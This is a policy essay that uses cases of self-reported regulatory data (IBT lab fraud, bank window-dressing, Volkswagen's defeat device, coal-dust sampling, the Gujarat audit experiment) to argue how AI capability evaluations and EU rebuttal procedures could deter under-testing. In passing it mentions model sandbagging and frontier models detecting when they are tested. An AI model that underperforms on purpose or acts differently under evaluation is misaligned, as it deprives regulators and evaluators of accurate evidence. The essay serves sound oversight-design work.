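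The client sometimes influenced the conclusions too. In 1975 IBT sent Monsanto a draft report that described one of Monsanto's PCB products as slightly tumour-causing. Monsanto asked IBT to write instead that the product did not appear to cause cancer, and IBT did. IBT was a separate company, but its income came from clients who wanted their products to look safe. An AI evaluator that depends on developers for contracts or access would face similar pressure.

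According to Hornstein, IBT had falsified data for more than 200 pesticides, and the scandal temporarily halted EPA's registration work. Some of the pesticides needed lengthy retesting. In October 1983 a federal judge in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and lying to the government, as EPA (1983) reported when it announced new standards for laboratories.

These standards, called good laboratory practice, cover laboratory management, animal care, documentation and data handling. The laboratory must write a plan before the study starts, keep the raw data, and have a quality-assurance unit independent of the study staff. Inspectors can then compare the final report with the original records. These rules make it much harder to invent measurements, such as a rat's weight, or to replace a dead rat without recording it.

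The rules didn't end fraud. In 1993, EPA told 13 companies to replace more than 290 studies by Craven Laboratories in Texas, after 12 former employees admitted wrongdoing. Thirty years later, an EPA reviewer became suspicious of two studies from Palamur, a laboratory in India. According to EPA, Indian inspectors found that Palamur had falsified data in most of 58 studies conducted since January 2020. The laboratory had been producing studies for more than three years by the time the reviewer became suspicious. GAO's *Pesticide Safety* (2014) had already concluded that EPA's laboratory inspections needed improvement.

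A well-documented study can also be a bad one. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry testing, objects that good laboratory practice doesn't guarantee a study's scientific quality. Hornstein describes a 1970s EPA audit of tests behind 23 randomly chosen pesticides, which found all but one of the tests unreliable and inadequate to show safety. Honest incompetence or a convenient choice of method could explain many such results.

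An equivalent standard for AI would make it harder for developers to leave out runs, swap model versions or select the best of ten attempts. But a developer could still test a model with too few tools and too little time, and keep perfect records of doing so. The test would pass an inspection of its records and still understate what the model can do.

### Chemicals in the EU

Until 2007, EU authorities generally had to show that an older industrial chemical was dangerous before they could restrict it. About 100,000 such chemicals were on the market, and officials selected only about 140 for full risk assessment. The EU's REACH regulation shifted the burden of proof to companies under the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit information about its hazards.

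The requirement is triggered by the quantity of the substance, which companies already record for business reasons. Like training compute, quantity is a crude measure of risk but fairly easy to check. The required evidence increases with the tonnage, from basic properties and simple tests to long-term animal studies. A company can sometimes avoid a test by arguing that its substance resembles one that somebody has already tested, much as a developer using the EU's Code of Practice can rely on an earlier, similar model.

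The agency first checks only that a file is complete. A company can normally start selling three weeks after submitting the file unless the agency objects. Registration therefore doesn't mean anyone has judged the data adequate. The agency later checks the quality of a sample of files. The law originally required the agency to check at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band, and the Commission raised this to 20% in 2020.

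The agency found that important safety information was missing in roughly three-quarters of the compliance checks it concluded in 2018. That figure probably overstates the problem across all files, because the agency picks files it has reasons to worry about, but it is still a poor result more than ten years after the law took effect. Companies often relied on comparisons with similar substances without justifying them well enough. They could normally keep selling while they filled the gaps, so in practice the "no data, no market" rule often kept a substance off the market only if it had no file at all.

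REACH still produced far more information than the old system and made companies pay for it. But a regulator that checks rebuttals only for completeness will accept some that are complete but bad.

### New drugs

American drug law shows why it matters what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. To keep the drug off the market, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had to repeatedly find the application inadequate. She was still doing so when doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects.

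In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to wait for FDA's approval before selling a new drug and to show that the drug is both safe and effective. Evidence that it works must come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, which usually means trials that compare patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't.

Before starting a first trial in people, a company must also submit its plan to FDA and wait 30 days, during which FDA can stop the trial. For later trials, the two commonly discuss the number of patients, the outcome to measure and the statistical analysis in advance, so the company can't easily switch to a more flattering outcome after seeing the results. When the company applies for approval, FDA gets data on individual patients, reruns important analyses and can inspect the hospitals, though it doesn't repeat the trials. Companies have still published their favourable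 trials much more often than the others, so doctors have seen more favourable evidence than FDA has.

A drug company has to prove that its drug works and that it is safe, and these two requirements create opposite incentives. If patients forget their pills and doctors record the wrong results in a trial of whether the drug works, an effective drug may look useless, so the company has a strong reason to run the trial well. A sloppy safety trial may miss real side effects, which helps the company. An AI developer making an inability argument, which claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, has the same incentive as a company running a safety trial, since careless testing tends to produce the result it wants.

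Drug researchers meet the same problem when they try to show that a new drug is no worse than an existing one, because a badly run trial can make any two drugs look alike. They have to show that the trial could have detected a difference. One way is to include a third group that gets a placebo. If the existing drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial can't support the claim that the new drug is no worse. An AI evaluator could similarly test a model known to have the dangerous skill. If that model also failed, the failure of the developer's model would be very little evidence that it lacks the skill.

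Safety evidence is limited even when everyone does the work properly. By the rule of three described earlier, a serious side effect that appears in none of 3,000 patients could still affect one patient in 1,000. The painkiller Vioxx was on the market for five years before its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA therefore requires companies to keep reporting side effects after approval.

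### What AI evaluation has and lacks

| | Used oil | Pesticides and EU chemicals | New drugs | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | Yes | For many kinds of harm | Plans reviewed trial by trial | For general benchmarks, but not for most dangerous capabilities |
| Stable object | A sample is stable | Yes | Yes | The weights can be, but tools and methods change |
| Who tests | Any handler | The company or a laboratory it pays | The company, with hospitals and contractors | Mostly the developer |
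| Can the regulator repeat the work? | Easily | Slowly and at great expense | It can repeat the analysis but seldom the trial | Often easily, if it has access |

The last row is more favourable to AI than one might expect, because many AI tests can be repeated quickly. Replacing a long-term animal study can take years, as EPA found after the IBT scandal. A regulator with a copy of a model's weights, or full access to the developer's servers, could rerun a multiple-choice benchmark on exactly the same model within hours. For many AI tests, the main obstacle is getting permission to repeat them, although human studies and long red-teaming campaigns would take longer.

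Repeating a test, though, checks the reported score and not whether the test was good enough. With oil the two are nearly the same, because any competent chemist should get about the same halogen reading. But an AI regulator that repeats a weak test gets the same low score. To learn more, it has to try harder than the developer did to draw out the model's capabilities, which takes skilled staff as well as access. AI testing has the further difficulty that frontier models can often detect it.

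In one respect, the pesticide and drug rules suit AI better than the used-oil rule, because they require regulators to judge many studies of different kinds, while oil handlers have to answer a narrow chemical question. A rebuttal based on general benchmarks could follow the used-oil rule fairly closely if the regulator specified the procedure. But a claim that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon needs something closer to a drug review, with study plans agreed beforehand and the underlying data open to inspection.

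### The cost of a strict burden

Drug approval has probably protected many patients, but it has also kept useful drugs from others. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. He argued that patients had lost more from this than they had gained from avoiding ineffective drugs. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries had seen one too. The size of the loss is still disputable. People harmed by an approved drug can often be identified, but hardly anyone knows which patients would have lived if an unapproved drug had reached them sooner.

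A strict burden of proof can also favour old products over better new ones. Hornstein criticises pesticide law for requiring evidence on new products before sale while older ones stayed on the market with poor data. Banning the older products quickly could also increase risk, because farmers might switch to something worse. When EPA banned many uses of the pesticide EDB, critics argued that the ban removed a small risk to people eating treated food and created a larger one for the workers who applied the substitutes.

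Sometimes a lighter burden protects people better. EPA once proposed to list all used oil as hazardous waste, but it worried that the stigma of that label would discourage recycling and lead to more dumping. A court ruled in 1988 that EPA couldn't use that stigma as a reason not to list the oil. In 1992 EPA again declined to list recycled oil, this time because it concluded that its new handling rules gave enough protection. The rebuttable presumption let EPA pursue people who mixed in solvents without treating every garage as a hazardous-waste site.

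These costs apply unevenly to AI. A developer that fails to rebut the EU's presumption can still sell its model if it meets the extra duties, so a strict burden costs the developer money but doesn't necessarily keep the model from users. Delayed drugs are a much closer comparison when a developer must withhold a model until it can rule out a danger, as some company safety policies have required.

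FDA has tried to reduce the harm from delay through accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. For serious diseases, a company can get a drug approved on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if it promises to confirm the benefit later. This gave some patients effective treatments years sooner. But several companies were slow to finish the promised trials, since the drug was already on sale and bad results could lead to its withdrawal. In 2022 Congress let FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

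## What did firms do when their own measurements set their duties?

Researchers have often compared regulated firms' reports with more independent measurements of the same thing. In the best-known cases, the reports erred in the firms' favour. Some firms invented numbers, some made what was being measured look better during the measurement, and others chose a convenient estimate or published only the results they liked.

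### Looking better on the day of the test

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, made the most important banks hold extra capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses). Regulators score each large bank on indicators such as its size, its links with other banks and its business abroad. A bank that reaches 130 points becomes a "global systemically important bank", and its capital requirement rises with roughly every further 100 points. The scores used year-end balance sheets, so a bank could lower its score by shrinking in December and growing back in January.

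*Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2018) uses supervisors' data on 97 euro-area banks to approximate these scores for every quarter from late 2014 to the end of 2017. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points at banks with no duty to report them, 5.5 points at banks that had to report them, and 13.9 points at the eight banks already in the top class. Among reporting banks, the fall was larger for those whose previous score lay within 20 or 30 points of a boundary. It was also larger at banks that relied heavily on repos. These are very short-term loans, secured on bonds or similar assets, and a bank can reduce them by letting them expire.

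This didn't prove that the capital rule was the cause. Business slows down in late December, several other rules also use year-end figures, and banks had adjusted their balance sheets for the year-end long before this rule existed. *GSIB scores and window dressing*, by the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, objects that the scores of banks outside the top class also move up and down at year-end, although those banks have nothing to gain. But banks just below the 130-point line have a good deal to gain by staying there.

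Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, had better data, covering 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010, six years before the rule took effect, to 2022. Before the rule, banks near a boundary and banks far from one behaved much alike at year-end. Afterwards, those near a boundary cut their privately traded derivatives much more. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in these contracts to the rule, some €30 trillion in face value or about 5% of the world total. In a later summary, Naylor et al. (2024) gave a range of 3% to 5%. The reaction was surprisingly large given that these contracts make up less than 7% of a bank's score. The evidence on repos was weaker.

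Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that the distortion lowered capital requirements for up to 13 EU banks between 2014 and 2020, three of which avoided the top class altogether.

The Basel Committee called window-dressing "unacceptable", according to its host, the Bank for International Settlements. In March 2024 the committee proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year, preferably of daily figures (Regulation Tomorrow, *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework*, 2024). Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, responded that the proposal lacked robust evidence. The committee still published its final amendments in October 2026 (Bank for International Settlements, *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework*, 2026). The US Federal Reserve has also proposed using averages for some indicators,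 along with smaller jumps in the capital requirement (Federal Register, 2026).

Averaging a bank's size over the year makes a brief reduction at year-end much less effective. A bank that shrinks by 10% for the last week of December lowers its year-end figure by 10% but its daily average by only 0.2%. To lower the average by 10%, it would have to be smaller all year, which is what the regulator wanted. A related rule on banks' borrowing offers some evidence that averaging changes behaviour. EU banks could calculate their ratio from quarter-end figures, while some other countries required daily averages. A study that Naylor and colleagues summarise found that EU banks withdrew from the repo market at quarter-end significantly more than banks in those countries did.

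Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure, and to run the pollution controls fully only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for over a year. It admitted what the software did in September 2015, when regulators wouldn't approve its 2016 models.

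One company's fraud isn't evidence of how common such fraud is. Lawful or arguably lawful choices can also produce large gaps between test and road emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the American tests, reported in 2014 that 15 new diesel cars in Europe emitted on average about seven times the EU limit on the road. Several manufacturers had programmed their cars to reduce pollution controls in cool weather and said this protected the engine. A regulator could easily see the gap, but had to dispute the engineering justification before it could accuse a manufacturer of cheating.

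From September 2017 the EU required new diesel models to pass a test on the road as well as in the laboratory. At first it let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and it later lowered this to 1.43 times. Road tests vary with traffic, weather and the driver, so they are less exact than laboratory tests, but they are also much harder for software to recognise.

### Convenient estimates and missing trials

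A bank estimates its trading risk, so it has more discretion over that figure than over its balance sheet. Under the Basel rules of the 2000s, a bank with an approved model calculated the loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Its capital requirement was at least three times that figure. Supervisors checked the model by counting the days on which losses exceeded the estimate. If there were five or more such days in a year, they raised the multiplier in steps, from three to at most four.

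Suppose a bank reports only 80% of its true risk. If its gains and losses follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about eight of the next 250 days, and its multiplier will rise from 3 to 3.75. The penalty then cancels the saving, since 0.8 × 3.75 = 3. But the bank keeps what it saved before those losses accumulated, which is very attractive if it is short of capital now.

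Weak banks seem to have taken advantage of this by under-reporting their risk. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used data on American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. When a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its own reported risk level substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was especially large in crises and at banks with big trading operations.

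An innocent explanation is that turbulent markets both reduce a bank's equity and cause larger losses than an honest model predicts. Begley and colleagues addressed this partly by using a jump in the benefit of under-reporting that the Basel rules create. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided the problem by comparing banks' risk estimates for loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, and the difference was greater for large, risky and opaque loans. Their estimates were also less closely related to the interest rate the borrower paid, which suggests that the estimates contained less information.

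Antidepressant trials show how much selective publication can distort the evidence, even when the trials themselves are sound. To get US approval, a company had to register its trials with the FDA and submit all the results, but it could choose which ones to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA records with the published results for 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients.

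Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA had judged positive. Of the 36 that the FDA had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published with results that agreed with the FDA's judgement. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to favour the drug, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

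Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held the papers back or journals had rejected them. Publication also didn't decide whether a drug got approved, so their study is weaker evidence about incentives than the banking studies. It is very good evidence about the effect of rules, though, because the same companies ran the same trials for both audiences, but only the FDA, and not the journals' readers, knew which trials existed before seeing the results.

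### Mines that sampled their own dust

Coal dust causes black lung, and a 1969 American law limits how much of it miners may breathe. The law left much of the sampling to mine operators. A miner wore a small pump that drew air through a filter, which the operator sent to a government laboratory. Miners objected to this arrangement, and James Weeks named his 2003 history of it, *The Fox Guarding the Chicken Coop*, after their objection.

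In *The accuracy of self-reported regulatory data*, Boden and Gold (1984) examined dust readings for three mining jobs at 54 large underground mines from 1976 to 1978. They compared the mine operators' readings with those of government inspectors. They also checked whether the logarithms of the operators' readings formed a bell curve (a log-normal distribution), because genuine dust readings usually fit this pattern and doctoring tends to distort it. Both methods suggested widespread under-reporting.

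Neither method is conclusive. Inspectors may choose dustier mines, which would exaggerate the gap, or operators may clean up for inspections, which would shrink it. A mixture of very different working conditions can also distort the curve. But the two methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to both mislead in the same direction.

In January 1991 Peabody, a large coal company, pleaded guilty to tampering with dust samples. That April the government cited operators for about 4,700 more filters whose oddly pale centres suggested that somebody had blown the dust off. The operators replied that rough handling could leave the same mark. The government lost because it couldn't show that the pale centres meant deliberate tampering.

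Operators could also get low readings within the rules by sampling on a shift that produced only half as much coal as usual, since less coal generally means less dust. New rules in 2014 raised the minimum to 80% of usual production and moved operators towards monitors that record dust continuously. Sampling on a low-production shift closely resembles under-elicitation, because the instrument works and the reading is accurate, but the miner breathes more dust on an ordinary day.

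### The Gujarat experiment

Nearly all these studies show a problem without offering a remedy. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test one.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit an independent audit every year. For each audit, auditors visited three times and measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. The factory chose and paid the auditor, much as Industrial Bio-Test's clients had done. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and made audit firms stop auditing a client after three years. It could also decertify an auditor for filing a false report.

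Audit prices suggested that the system wasn't working, because they were so low that many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At a textile plant, the most common type in the study, the required measurements alone would have cost roughly 40,000.

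The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system, in which:

- they assigned the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later;
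- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system without warning the auditors, which let Duflo and colleagues compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. The second row of the table follows from their regression estimates.

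| | Old system, auditors | Old system, re-checks | New system, auditors | New system, re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimney dust readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of factories above the limit for chimney dust, but re-checks found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, presumably because a factory that barely complies looks less suspicious than a spotless one. Some of the factories given these readings were much cleaner. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to make up a compliant reading than to take a real one, so part of the false reporting was corner-cutting that didn't help the clean factories.

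The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table shows.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Nearly all of this came from cleaner waste water at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's habits explain this fairly well, since honest reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator would act on them. It rarely threatened closure or cut off the power when a factory was slightly over the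 limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the effect, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those factories already had bad records.

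The experiment also can't separate the effects of the package's parts. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to earn bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses mattered. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because higher pay without checks doesn't reward accuracy, and checks do less good if a factory can still choose the most lenient auditor.

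The trial lasted only two years. With more time, people might have learned how to beat the system, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking. About 30% of the factories submitted no audit each year, with little difference between the two systems, and the worst polluters may be the most likely not to submit one. But the reform was cheap. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost $1,300 per factory, including cleanup, and produced benefits of $7,300.

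### When understatement was large

Banks distorted their figures most near a boundary, as the payoff inequality for AI developers would predict. They also distorted more when capital was scarce and when they held loans whose risk nobody else could easily estimate. Knowing when they would be measured made it easier for banks to distort their results, as did Volkswagen's ability to recognise when its cars were being tested. In Gujarat, firms that wanted low readings hired the people who took them, and formal safeguards such as certification and rotation did little under that arrangement.

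Each remedy that worked, or probably did, addressed a particular kind of manipulation, so a regulator that expects one kind can easily be defenceless against the others. Re-checks catch false readings, but they would have found nothing wrong with a bank's December accounts, which were accurate for December, so the Basel Committee turned to averages. Averages would be useless against a drug company that leaves out whole trials, because somebody has to know that the trials took place.

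These remedies relied little on proof of intent. Gujarat's auditors lost money for being inaccurate, whatever their reasons. By contrast, the American mine regulator had to prove tampering, and it lost thousands of cases at once.

These cases show that firms can greatly distort their reports under ordinary commercial pressure, but they are much weaker evidence of how often firms do so. Researchers look for misreporting where they already suspect it, and a study that finds honest reporting makes a less interesting paper.

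### How far the comparison with AI holds

All the firms in these cases reported something that other people could define and, usually, measure. Two technicians measuring emissions from the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a large gap means something has gone wrong. Even a bank's risk estimate can be compared with its actual losses each day, and its supervisor can count how often the losses exceeded the estimate. AI capability has no agreed measure like these. If an outside tester gets a much higher score than the developer did, the developer can reply that the tester used better tools, and this may well be true.

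Under-testing is easier to excuse than a false dust reading because a developer can say that it gave its model a reasonable computing budget and standard tools, and there is no numerical limit, like the milligram limit for dust, to prove it wrong. The closest parallel is the car makers' claim that weaker pollution controls protected the engine.

Bunching is also harder to detect in capability evaluations. Investigators in Gujarat could look for readings just under the limit for chimney dust, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Company thresholds such as "significantly help" a novice build a weapon have no obvious point just below them. Training compute has a numerical threshold, so a cluster of models just under it, at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be visible, but stopping there is legal.

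Even with a numerical pass mark, an AI regulator would have few results to study, whereas the Gujarat audits supplied more than 13,000 readings. A regulator with ten rebuttals might know that one honest score in ten would land just under the mark. Four or more scores in that band would be suspicious, since honest developers would produce that many only about 1% of the time. Gujarat's auditors put 37% of all readings in the corresponding band, when re-checks found 10% there. If developers cheated on that scale, the regulator would see four or more about half the time. If cheating only doubled the honest share to 20%, the regulator would see four or more about one time in eight. Duflo and colleagues learned the honest share only by measuring again, which no one has done for AI rebuttals.

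AI is in some ways easier to check. Pollution varies from week to week, so a re-check ten days later may differ for innocent reasons, but a model's weights stay the same. An inspector could verify the number of runs, the version of the model and the score on a fixed benchmark. The comparison with mines, factories and drug trials is strong for these facts, but much weaker for whether the developer tried hard enough.

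Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, but a similar approach may not expose a model's dangerous capabilities. A dirty diesel pollutes on every trip, so anyone with the right instruments can detect it during normal driving. Customers would also soon notice in everyday use if a supposedly mediocre model was brilliant. But hardly any of them ask it to design a pathogen, so a model that could do so might serve millions of people for years without anyone noticing.

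## How could a rebuttal procedure make honest testing the better choice?

In the earlier invented example, a developer gained €4.5 million on average by testing its model weakly. A rebuttal procedure can remove that gain by changing any term in the developer's calculation: its chance of release after weak elicitation (*pL*) or full elicitation (*pH*), the saving from release (*S*), the chance of discovery (*d*), the penalty (*F*) and the business it loses because of a low score (*R*).

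| Design choice | What it changes | Where AI rules have it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher standard of proof | Lowers *pL* and *pH* | Partly, in the EU guidelines |
| Duties until release | Removes the reward for delay | EU AI Act |
| Test plans registered beforehand | Lowers *pL* | No AI law |
| Disclosure of every run, version and budget | Lowers *pL*, raises *d* | Partly, in the EU's Code of Practice |
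| Tests without refusal training | Lowers *pL* | Code of Practice, if the company has such a version |
| Regulator's own result takes precedence | Lowers *pL* | Only a proposal in the EU |
| Testers assigned and paid independently | Lowers *pL*, raises *d* | No AI law; under the Code, the provider picks the tester |
| Release that lapses or reopens | Lowers *S* | EU guidelines allow reopening |
| Penalties and whistleblower protection | Raises *F* and *d* | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
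| Duties that rise in steps | Lowers *S* at each line | Company frameworks |
| No exit | Makes *pL* and *pH* zero | California, New York and Illinois |

### Making weak evidence count for less

A higher standard of proof helps only if it reduces the chance of release more for weak evidence than for strong evidence. Suppose a stricter standard cuts both chances by 20 points, *pL* from 70% to 50% and *pH* from 30% to 10%. The developer gains as much from weak testing as before, and honest developers of harmless models fail more often. A standard that demands proof of effort works better. For example, the regulator could require evidence that the same test set-up elicits the skill from a model known to have it. If this cuts *pL* to 40% and leaves *pH* at 30%, weak testing gains the developer €2 million and costs it €3.5 million. The Commission's guidelines raise the standard with the word "manifestly"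 but don't require proof of effort.

Registering a test plan stops a developer from choosing its tests after seeing the results. The plan would name the tests, tools, budget per attempt and number of attempts, along with the result that would defeat the rebuttal. The EU timetable suits this because a provider that files before its model exists can't have seen the scores. But good elicitation involves improvising. If a model fails for lack of a tool, the tester should add the tool, even if the plan doesn't list it. So the plan should set a minimum effort and let testers do more, as long as they record what they changed.

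A full log of runs would reveal whether a developer had run ten batches and reported only the best. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could supply all the tests in one open-source program, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, which already covers their four question-and-answer benchmarks. The developer could then submit the program's logs instead of its own account of the tests. A developer could still run the tests privately first, so the regulator would also want its computing records. If the regulator published the score behind each release, customers would see it too, which would raise *R*.

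Testing a version of the model without refusal training keeps evaluators from mistaking refusals for inability. It also fits the Commission's position that safeguards can't support a rebuttal. But the company has to make and guard a model that will answer almost anything, and a thief would want that model more than the released one. This drawback matters little for a developer that plans to publish its weights, since users can remove the refusals themselves.

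The regulator can also test the model and use its own result. If it retests a share *q* of files, chosen at random, and always finds the true result, weak elicitation raises the chance of release by only (1 − *q*) × 40 points. In the example, weak elicitation is no longer worthwhile for the developer once the regulator retests more than 56% of files, even if it never fines anyone. A regulator that gets a few rebuttals a year could retest them all.

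Hobbhahn and colleagues add the condition that the regulator use the developer's own methods. This suits a comparison of general ability, but if the claim is that a model can't break into a network, any method a realistic attacker could use should count.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, already describes good testing in fairly demanding terms. It is meant for models in the systemic-risk class, not for rebuttals.

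Providers that sign the Code agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk of model sandbagging. The chapter suggests fine-tuning the model and adjusting its computing budget, scaffolding and tools. They must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and with at least the tools it will probably have in ordinary use.

The chapter also addresses common reasons why honest testing understates a model's capabilities. Testers must have enough time, with 20 business days given as a suitable minimum for most risks. They must also have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Where appropriate, they get access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter's example is a helpful-only version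 "if it exists", so a company can avoid testing such a version by never making one.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the provider only has to take the extra uncertainty into account. Providers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the evaluators' questions.

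The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises large models, receives all evaluation results relevant to the risk, a description of the elicitation, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will usually reveal a common problem. If the model refused in 40% of attempts, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one sample shows a refusal. If it refused in 10%, the chance is only 41%, but the AI Office can ask for more samples.

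Most of this would suit a claim that a model lacks a particular dangerous capability. A provider must evaluate its model anyway while it waits for a decision on its rebuttal, so it could submit the same evidence for both purposes and would save little by testing badly.

The Code is less suited to the EU's comparison of general ability. If a provider does everything it can to raise its own model's score, while the reference model's score comes from one plain run, a mediocre model may look advanced. Testing every model with the same fixed procedure is fairer for this comparison.

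The Code also lets the provider decide which results are "relevant" and when testing has gone far enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers don't have to disclose such choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. In a rebuttal, the most useful disclosure would be why the testers stopped. It would be reasonable to stop because the last three improvements added nothing, but testers who stopped because the score was below the limit would be admitting that they quit while the result still favored the provider.

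### A checklist for reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give a more exact list of what to report. They consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A report should identify the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. It should state which results would rule a capability in or out, what would falsify its conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. It should also disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreement among them.

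Some of these details matter more than they seem to. McCaslin and colleagues describe how OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory procedures from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change is reasonable, but it lowers scores, so a reader who didn't know about it would underestimate the model.

STREAM is a standard for reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues say it doesn't grade the evaluations themselves. A developer could meet every criterion when reporting a weak test, or describe one evaluation perfectly and omit another. To use STREAM for rebuttals, the regulator would need to combine its checklist with a complete log of runs and a minimum standard of elicitation. The regulator would also have to extend the checklist to hacking, which McCaslin and colleagues think would be relatively straightforward.

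### Who picks and pays the tester

Random assignment, central payment and re-checks together made auditors in the Gujarat experiment much more honest. Under the Code of Practice, providers choose their own outside evaluators and explain the choice to the AI Office. A provider that wants a low score can therefore pick a qualified evaluator with a reputation for leniency.

The AI Office is working on a partial remedy. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and the office discussed this system with 19 organisations in July 2026. Evaluators should know the field and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Scoring would exclude the worst evaluators, but a provider could still shop among those that qualify.

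These requirements cover evaluators that providers engage, but not the experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model under Article 92, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Those experts are the closest thing in the Act to Gujarat's assigned auditors. Article 92 was written for compliance checks and investigations of systemic risk, so a provider might dispute its use in a rebuttal. The Commission could avoid the dispute by asking the provider to accept the experts voluntarily and treating a refusal as a gap in the provider's evidence.

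The largest developers have recently given outside evaluators access on terms the developers set. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic also expects evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially.

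Redaction can still remove a great deal, as it did from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took more than eleven weeks and about fifteen staff interviews, and that METR took no payment beyond free use of the models. A regulator deciding on a rebuttal should see the full text even if the public can't. The best substitute for the public is a review by someone who has seen both versions. METR (2026) provided one for Anthropic's earlier sabotage report, assessing the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them.

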